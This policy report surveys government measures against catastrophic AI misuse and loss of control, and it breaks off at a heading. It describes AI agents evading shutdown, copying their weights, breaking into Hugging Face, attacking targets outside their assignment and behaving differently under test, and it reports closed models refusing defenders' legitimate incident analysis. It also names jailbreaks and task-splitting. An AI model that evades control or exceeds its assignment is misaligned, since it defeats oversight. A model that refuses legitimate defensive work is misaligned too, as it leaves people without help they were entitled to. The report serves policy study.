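# Government policy against catastrophic misuse and loss of control of advanced AI

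## What are these policies meant to prevent, and where can a government intervene?

General-purpose AI models learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write software, answer scientific questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Most AI law concerns everyday effects such as discrimination, privacy or fraud. Since 2023, some governments have also begun to make policy about a much rarer kind of event, in which a frontier model contributes to mass death or to damage on the scale of a natural disaster. This policy is still limited. The few American statutes mostly require disclosure, while proposals range from screening synthetic DNA orders to halting AI development altogether.

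### The threats

Misuse is harm that a person or group causes deliberately with the help of AI. For example, a gang might use an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself) to probe hospital networks for weak points and write code that locks the hospitals' records for ransom. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The scale of this threat is still an open question.

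The gravest form of misuse is using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, which officials group as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). For example, someone with a grudge and a year of college biology might rely on a model to correct each failed attempt at growing a dangerous virus. Policy tries to limit uplift, the ability that AI adds to what that person could have done with a search engine and a library. The evidence for uplift is less settled here than for cybercrime. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out such help does not show that novices can now build these weapons.

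Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. This can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a company might let an AI agent manage its servers and instruct it to keep a service running. The agent could treat a planned shutdown as a fault to prevent, lock out the administrators and move its work to machines they cannot reach.

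Autonomous self-replication is one route to that outcome, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. An agent with access to a cloud account might rent servers with stolen card details and copy its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to them. Any person or AI system that has the weights can run the model, so switching off the original would then achieve little.

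Experts disagree about how severe an event must be to count as "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI is general-purpose AI) refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and their example is human extinction.

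A duty to report only irrecoverable loss of control would produce reports too late to be useful, so regulators have good reason to prefer wording that also covers milder incidents. But broader wording can cause false alarms. A US Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote would count any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, includes a coding assistant that ignores a request. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, based on research published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control under their own strict definition. That judgement predates the incidents of summer 2026.

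### Why misuse and loss of control call for different measures

Because misuse involves a human perpetrator, a company can refuse that person an account, the police can trace and arrest them, and the prospect of arrest may deter others. Biological and chemical plots also require someone to buy equipment and materials.

With loss of control, there is no culprit to arrest or customer to turn away. The system may be running inside the company that built it, before any release, with every user vetted. No known threat would deter a model as prison deters people. Measures therefore have to act on the system and its developer. According to Bengio and colleagues, the risk depends partly on how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can create new cloud servers has opportunities to replicate that a customer-service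 chatbot lacks, regardless of who uses it.

Misuse and loss of control also require different tests. Evaluators can test for misuse by posing as malicious users and recording how much help they get. To test for loss of control, they need to know how a system behaves outside the test, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use.

Misuse and loss of control overlap. Fines and liability can deter a developer from being careless, even though they cannot deter its model. Someone may deliberately release an agent and leave it unsupervised, which is both misuse and loss of control. Skill at finding software flaws helps both criminals and agents breaking out of their test environments.

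### The points of intervention

A government has roughly six places to act between the manufacture of a chip and the aftermath of a disaster.

The earliest point where a government can intervene is computing hardware. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and export controls can keep those chips from particular countries. The United States introduced such controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. They apply to every threat described above, but they also restrict harmless uses, because a chip that could train a weapons model could also train a medical one. At the training stage, a government can require developers to notify it of any training run above a set size. Notification doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it lets officials identify which projects to examine before the model exists.

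At release, the natural measure is to test the model for dangerous capabilities before the developer offers it to others. This step matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

After release, companies that host models can check the identity of users who seek access to sensitive abilities. A later point of intervention is the supply of physical materials. A firm that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious ones. This works whichever model the buyer consulted, including one downloaded years earlier, but it does not stop cyberattacks. The last point is after an incident, when the basic measure is a duty to report it. California requires a report within 15 days of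 discovery, and New York within 72 hours.

Checking users and screening DNA orders do almost nothing to prevent loss of control, and a test at release comes too late for a system that escapes during training. A policy focused on customers and materials can therefore address terrorism quite thoroughly and still not cover what happens on the developer's own premises.

### Where the law draws the line at catastrophe

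The American definition of the event these duties exist to prevent comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

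The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this almost word for word. The European Code, by contrast, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code names four risks that providers must always assess.

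| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | No figure |
| Property damage | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | No figure |
| Dangers named | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same as California | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
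| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations creates a presumption under the AI Act |
| Annual revenue for the fullest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No figure |

The American casualty threshold changed during drafting. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives it as more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an early New York text with a threshold of 100 or more. The change probably matters less than it seems, because the definition concerns foreseeable risks, and nobody can predict a biological attack precisely enough to say it would injure 60 people rather than 110.

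Both American laws make important exclusions. They leave out risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which writes the idea of uplift into law. They also leave out lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military use. Their definition also requires a "single incident". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes pathways that range from a model's rapid theft of its own weights to a gradual disempowerment of humans. A gradual process would fall outside the American definition, as would ten thousand small frauds. The Code has no such limit, and it covers manipulation of large populations, which neither American law names. But it gives a developer no numerical threshold to check itself against.

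### How thresholds decide who is covered

A definition of catastrophe does not tell a company whether the law applies to it. For that, legislators use thresholds, most often of training computation. The unit is one arithmetical operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four more to calculate how that parameter should be adjusted. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the estimate counts only those.

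Suppose two companies each train a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Each initial run uses 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the American threshold of 10^26. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The first company uses 0.5 × 10^25 operations for this later training, which brings its total to 9.5 × 10^25, still below the threshold. The second uses 1.5 × 10^25, which brings its total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the rule applies. Both totals are more than nine times the European threshold.

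Revenue then determines which rules a covered company must follow. If the second company and its affiliates took in 400 million dollars last year, it is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. If they took in more than 500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York first planned to use a threshold based on the cost of computing, which TechRepublic puts at 100 million dollars. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace that threshold with the revenue test.

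Computation is attractive as a measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. But it is an imperfect proxy for danger, since it can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. In a statement issued with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the European Code said that they had written for about 5 to 15 providers, and that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

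The threshold can also miss capable models, because some techniques add ability without much training. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains owe more to refinement after the initial training run and to extra computing while the model works on an answer. California's formula counts the refinement but does not mention the computing used to answer. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also pass abilities to a model well below the threshold. The revenue test leaves another gap, since a laboratory with rich investors but no customers escapes the heavier duties. The California legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and it told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

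### From Bletchley to the summer of 2026

The 10^26 figure predates both state laws. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the federal government of training runs above that size and to share their safety test results. Days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

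Binding rules came from the EU, California and New York. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, and the Commission was set to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, convened a group of experts, and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

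In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other disclosures followed. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

The order also highlights a gap in the year-old statute, SB 53. Under the statute, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without injury, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report a break-in by AI agents that hurts nobody. Newsom asked his officials to advise by November 16, 2026 on widening the definition to cover a range of loss-of-control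 incidents, including those the large developers had just disclosed.

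## How can a government stop criminals and terrorists from using AI to cause large-scale harm?

Cyberattacks are the best case for judging these measures because criminals already use AI for them and governments have measured what the models can do. Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack requires only a computer, an internet connection and skill, and a model can supply the skill. An attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid for long enough could kill many people, though nobody has publicly documented an AI-assisted attack with that result.

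### How much AI adds to an attacker's abilities

The most informative public test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

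In May the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company's models had this ability. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain part of the difference between the two models' results on that attack.

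The simulated network was an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show how well it could attack a well-defended one.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to check. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers told the model it was doing authorised security testing, and they split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Some passwords the model listed as obtained did not work, so people still had to check its results. Some security researchers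 objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to verify its account.

A year later, on the night of November 26, 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an attempt to get into its systems and took some services offline. Two days later it confirmed that this was a deliberate attack. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that the department had found no evidence of compromised personal data and that payments continued. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", according to WSOC-TV (2026). He did not say which tools, or what they had done. The attackers' identity was still unknown, and *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK,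 2026) cautioned against treating his assessment as a completed forensic finding.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. In these attacks, a model operates ordinary hacking software, reads the results and tries again. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no ability that ordinary criminals lacked, but that their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. If that is the main effect of AI so far, repairing old weaknesses protects a network whichever model the attacker uses.

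### Checking users and filtering their requests

A government could require developers to verify the identity of anyone who uses a model's sensitive abilities. Suppose a ransomware gang opens an account to look for flaws in hospital software. The developer would ask for an identity document or a company registration, check the name against sanctions lists and earlier bans, and link everything the account does to that name. If the gang misused the model, the developer could ban the person as well as the email address, and the police would have a name to investigate.

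A criminal gang can get around identity checks by using stolen documents, a hijacked account or a reseller that doesn't check its customers. A foreign intelligence service can register a real company to pass them. Identity checks stop careless or poor offenders better than organised ones, and they make every honest user hand over personal data.

Since a user's name doesn't show what they intend, developers also filter requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still gains little.

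This margin hinders defenders, who often ask the same questions as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's engineers asked leading closed models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the company, told a Swiss broadcaster that his team had to use open models instead (*Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*).

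### Giving the strongest tools to vetted defenders

Vetted access is meant to spare defenders that problem. The developer offers the public a version of its model with strict filters, and gives a version of the same model with fewer filters to organisations it has checked, such as software makers, banks and government agencies. These organisations use it to search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version of Anthropic's strongest model and Mythos 5 as the restricted one.

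OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, named it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the filters through a programme called Daybreak, and the company itself decides who qualifies and how fast the group grows.

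Vetting users does not make the model reliable. A hospital's security team could pass every check and still cause damage if the model attacks targets outside its assignment. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that a pre-release Astra, tested by AISI with its cyber filters off, did this in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

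### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took away Anthropic's power to choose who could use its AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government several times about the planned release of Fable and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's filters.

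Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic the next day. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

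The letter was an "is informed" notice, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which permits interim controls on emerging technology. The department had often sent such notices about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

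The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review argues that export law covers the release of technology or source code, and that the department decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the authority plausible for the weights and arguably for dangerous answers, but much less clear for all use of a model. It notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreign remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

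The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders had only its tests to examine because Lutnick had given the company no specific details of the danger.

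In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked him whether other, unrestricted models had the same abilities and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the statute requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, testified in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order or needed to.

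On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter from him reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30 he ended the licence requirement for both models, which had been in force for 18 days. The letter quoted in Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) removes the requirement entirely, although S&P Global later called this a partial reversal. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back. Access to both models returned on July 1.

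Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to warn it promptly of misuse. It also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

The episode showed that Washington can remove a closed model from the world market within hours. But an export order is a blunt tool for this purpose, since the National Security Agency lost access to the newest Mythos along with everyone else. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Kessler instead pointed to the nominally voluntary pre-release reviews in a June executive order, and added that companies now knew his bureau could limit a model's distribution if they didn't take part.

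### Cloud customers, shared warnings and prosecution

An attacker who avoids the big developers still needs computers to run a model on, and will often rent them. A know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to verify each renter's identity, keep records, and close accounts they link to attacks. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. It would have required providers to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later.

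The rule would work better against large training projects than against individual attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run on the institute's simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. A provider looking for unusual spending would never notice such small payments, so it would have to verify even its smallest customers. A determined gang could still rent from a provider in a country without the rule or buy its own machines.

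Companies that each see only part of an attack can respond better if they share information. For example, a developer that bans an account for probing hospital networks can send the technical traces to rival developers and the government, who then search their own systems for the same attacker. The June executive order set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part and to give officials its threat reports before publication. A common severity scale would help recipients decide which warnings to act on first. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much ability the technique adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the government had had such a scale in June, it could at least have tested Amazon's report against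 it.

Longer prison sentences would probably add little. British law already allows life imprisonment for a computer attack that seriously damages human welfare or national security, whatever tools the attacker used. The likelihood of arrest is the deterrent, and the intruders at the Department for Work and Pensions were still unidentified in early December. Penalties may have more effect on middlemen whom the courts can reach, such as a reseller who knowingly supplies accounts to gangs.

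### Patching before attackers catch up

Repairing the systems that attackers want to enter is the measure that depends least on identifying anyone. A vetted defender uses a strong AI model to search its software for flaws, then confirms which ones are real. The software's maker writes a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. AI speeds up the search more than the other steps. Installation can still take months in a hospital that cannot switch off its equipment, and a criminal can study the published fix to learn where the flaw was.

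Governments can set deadlines for that last stage. A 2021 US directive gave civilian federal agencies two weeks, in most cases, to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were known to be using. After the November attack, the British government ordered a rapid assessment of defences across departments. It also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which, as introduced in November 2025, would extend security duties to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers.

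Some security specialists conclude that governments should spread strong models widely. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He also argues that attackers have little reason to rely on closed models whose owners monitor their use. In July, he observed that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years without transforming crime. The NCSC's findings since September weaken that observation, but his argument that defenders outnumber attackers still stands. However, it applies only to organisations with the staff to use the tools, and attackers look for organisations that lack such staff.

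### What a delay buys when the weights are public

Every control on accounts fails once people can download an equally capable model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, a US security company, found in autumn 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Built-in refusals also offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's test tasks, the institute asked again until it complied.

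In July 2026 AISI judged that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their results appear in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table compares models on the 32-step attack.

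| Model | Weights | Announced | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The first open-weight model to complete the whole test did so less than four months after the first closed model. Kimi K3's average progress roughly equalled that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older, but it was still much weaker at the hardest work. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest closed models took complete control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

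So restricting closed models gives defenders perhaps half a year, which helps only if they use it to patch software. The June suspension took up a significant part of that time. Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, about a tenth of the lead, although they could still use Anthropic's older models.

A government could try to lengthen the delay by restricting open weights. The argument is that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a developer can correct a closed model's filters within weeks, as Anthropic did in June. The companies that make this argument also sell closed models. Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports his remark alongside the bank Revolut's claim that it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers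 from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. A ban would send such customers back to a few large suppliers.

Researchers would also be worse off, because some safety work, including part of AISI's, requires access to model weights. So would any organisation that cannot send confidential data to an outside company.

The objection from liberty is more about state power than about the market. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that letting government decide which kinds of model may exist gives it a way to interfere with access to information. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects officials to restrict open models first and then apply the same reasoning to public access, foreign customers and data centres, with each step looking sensible by itself. He accepts, however, that the security risks are real, and that the filters which satisfied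 Washington about Fable cannot work on a model whose users can train them out. He advises supporters of open models to fund research into removing dangerous abilities so thoroughly that nobody can easily restore them.

The Chinese companies Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before releasing them, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. DeepSeek has announced that it may withhold the weights of a model at the frontier of a dangerous field unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Outsiders have not yet established whether further training restores the abilities that Tencent and Moonshot reduced.

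The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not bind their makers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. In autumn 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, with possible limits on "world-leading" language models. The plan was still a draft in late November. If it becomes law, American developers who stop publishing weights will have less reason to fear that Chinese rivals will take their place, and Western companies that now depend on Chinese models will have to find another supplier.

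## How can a government keep AI from helping to make weapons of mass destruction?

Unlike a cyberattack, a weapon of mass destruction takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a government can still intervene after someone gets dangerous advice from a model. Where it should intervene depends on the weapon, because nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons are hard to make for different reasons.

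### What holds an attacker back

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large industrial plants can produce and which states guard closely. The basic physics has been public for decades, so a terrorist group gains little from a chatbot that explains it. AI could be more useful to a government with a weapons programme, but inspections and export controls restrain governments better than a chatbot's refusals do.

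A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one takes little knowledge. The obstacle is again getting the material, since hospitals and industrial firms need licences to hold strong radioactive sources. Such a weapon could make part of a city unusable but would probably kill few people.

Making chemical weapons requires trained chemists, a suitable plant and ingredients that many countries control, and the amount needed grows with the number of intended victims. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had science graduates, money and its own factory, but it still struggled with production. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. AI can speed up design. In 2022, researchers at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, though they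 did not make any of them. There is much less public evidence on whether AI helps people produce chemical weapons than on whether it helps them produce biological ones.

A biological weapon needs no rare material, and ordinary research laboratories own the equipment. If the pathogen spreads from person to person, the size of the release doesn't limit the harm. Most attackers lack the necessary knowledge and laboratory skill, but AI might supply both. Policy therefore concentrates on biology. The few past attacks suggest that skill has been a barrier. Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons and failed. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*), and the FBI concluded that their sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

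### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public test of whether AI supplies that skill took place in a laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

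The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The groups differed by one person, which is no evidence that AI helped novices finish.

Other measures slightly favored the AI group. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the trial tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They had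 not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its planners expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. Such a doubling would raise the share who finish from 6.6% to about 12%, which would matter a good deal if many people were trying. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

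The trial also doesn't measure an attacker's overall chance of success. The participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so their success rates probably overstate what a lone novice could do. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a more practised user might get more out of it. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so refusals probably don't explain the result.

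The models' mistakes partly explain this result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier. This makes the result less reassuring about later models, because developers can correct bad advice much faster than a novice can learn hands-on skills. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

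AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Researchers don't yet know how much of that advantage carries over to laboratory work.

### What developers report about newer models

By October 2026 no public laboratory trial had tested novices with that year's models. The main evidence about those models comes from the companies that sell them, which judge their own products against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it gives people with basic training significant help in making a known weapons agent. It crosses the higher one if it helps experts create a novel agent more dangerous than any known one. OpenAI calls these levels "High" and "Critical", and Anthropic calls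 them CB-1 and CB-2. The distinction matters for defence because a novel agent might get past both the lists that DNA suppliers check and the vaccines that governments hold.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The uplift finding is compatible with the trial's, since it concerns a much stronger model and more capable users. But Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it cannot publish the most informative details without helping attackers.

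Besides chatbots, models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text also matter. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that such models had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively small model can do this work if it trains on good biological data. A model that small would fall far below California's compute threshold.

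Automation might weaken the skill barrier too. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. If robotic laboratories come to need less human help, firms that rent them out will have to check their customers as carefully as DNA suppliers do.

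### Testing models with classified knowledge

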